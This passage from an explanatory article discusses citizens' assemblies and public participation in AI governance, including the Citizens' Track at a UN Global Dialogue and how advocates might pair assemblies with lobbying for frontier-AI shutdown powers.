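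Davies works for Connected by Data, a British non-profit organisation that has tried both parts of this approach. In 2023 members of its People's Panel on AI spent four days following the UK's AI Safety Summit, questioned experts who had attended and wrote recommendations. In 2025 it helped teachers run classroom discussions about AI for Britain's education ministry. More than 1,000 pupils took part over six weeks, and Davies says the results changed government standards for AI in schools. He is describing his own organisation's work, but his account fits the pattern that advice has more effect when somebody in government has asked for it.

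The Citizens' Track launched its white paper on 7 July at a breakfast meeting, an official side event of the UN Dialogue according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*. It also presented a book of more than 80 examples of public participation in AI, according to Connected by Data (2026).

The Dialogue itself was open only to vetted delegates, according to Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries. The United Nations wanted outside organisations to nominate speakers at the level of "senior representative or equivalent", which would exclude most members of a citizens' panel.

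The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs found growing agreement: AI's benefits and wider effects, unequal access to technology and skills, human rights and child protection, and international cooperation. The last includes "multistakeholder engagement", but none of the four is a commitment to public deliberation.

On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, 180 people met at the UN's Geneva headquarters for talks that included a session on the Citizens' Track. In discussions earlier that day, participants complained that international meetings on AI offered "symbolic inclusion" and did not explain how outside input affected the results, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

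The campaign now aims to support hundreds of community assemblies and to secure ways for their results to feed into the next Dialogue, scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It has spent the autumn designing a toolkit for local groups that want to hold an assembly. These self-organised groups could hear from people an online consultation would miss, but their participants would not be a representative sample.

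The campaign's goals are also very broad. Davies asks for human oversight to cover decisions made before an AI system is released, which is relevant to loss of control, but gives as much weight to education, language and access. If the organisers want to learn from the 2027 Dialogue what people think about a slowdown, they will have to ask every assembly about it in the same words.

### Combining assemblies and advocacy

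Advocates can lobby for an assembly. In Ireland, for example, they could press the government to hold the assembly that parliament's AI committee has recommended and to include control of frontier AI in its remit. They should also ask for a date by which ministers must reply to each recommendation. Such lobbying is elite persuasion, but a minister can agree to an assembly without accepting the campaigners' view of AI. It may therefore be an easier request than a ban on superintelligence, especially if ministers are unsure what voters would tolerate.

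Advocates can also use an assembly's findings to support a bill. A campaigner who says that extinction is a serious risk gives an MP one side of an argument. If 100 randomly chosen citizens hear from both sides and 80 of them want an emergency shutdown power, a report of that result gives the MP some evidence of what informed voters would accept. The MP should still ask who paid for the assembly and who wrote the question. The evidence would be more convincing if the campaign had promised beforehand to publish the result whatever it was.

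A campaign could also start with the law. Parliament could soon pass a shutdown power that expires after three years unless MPs renew it, and a citizens' assembly could review it in the third year. The country would have some protection in the meantime, and the assembly could judge how ministers had used the power. The risk is that opponents could let the law expire without having to repeal it. Parliament could instead make the power permanent and require ministers to respond to the assembly's review. That would protect the law better but put less pressure on the government to improve it.

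After an assembly ends, someone has to keep asking what happened to its proposals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that scholars of AI and democracy focus too much on sortition and deliberation, and too little on lasting publics that shape how people act together. Unions, patients' groups and campaign organisations can do this follow-up work. But if the assembly rejected a policy they favoured, they would have to decide whether to keep campaigning for it. If they continued, legislators who had heard them praise the assembly could reasonably ask why they were opposing its decision.
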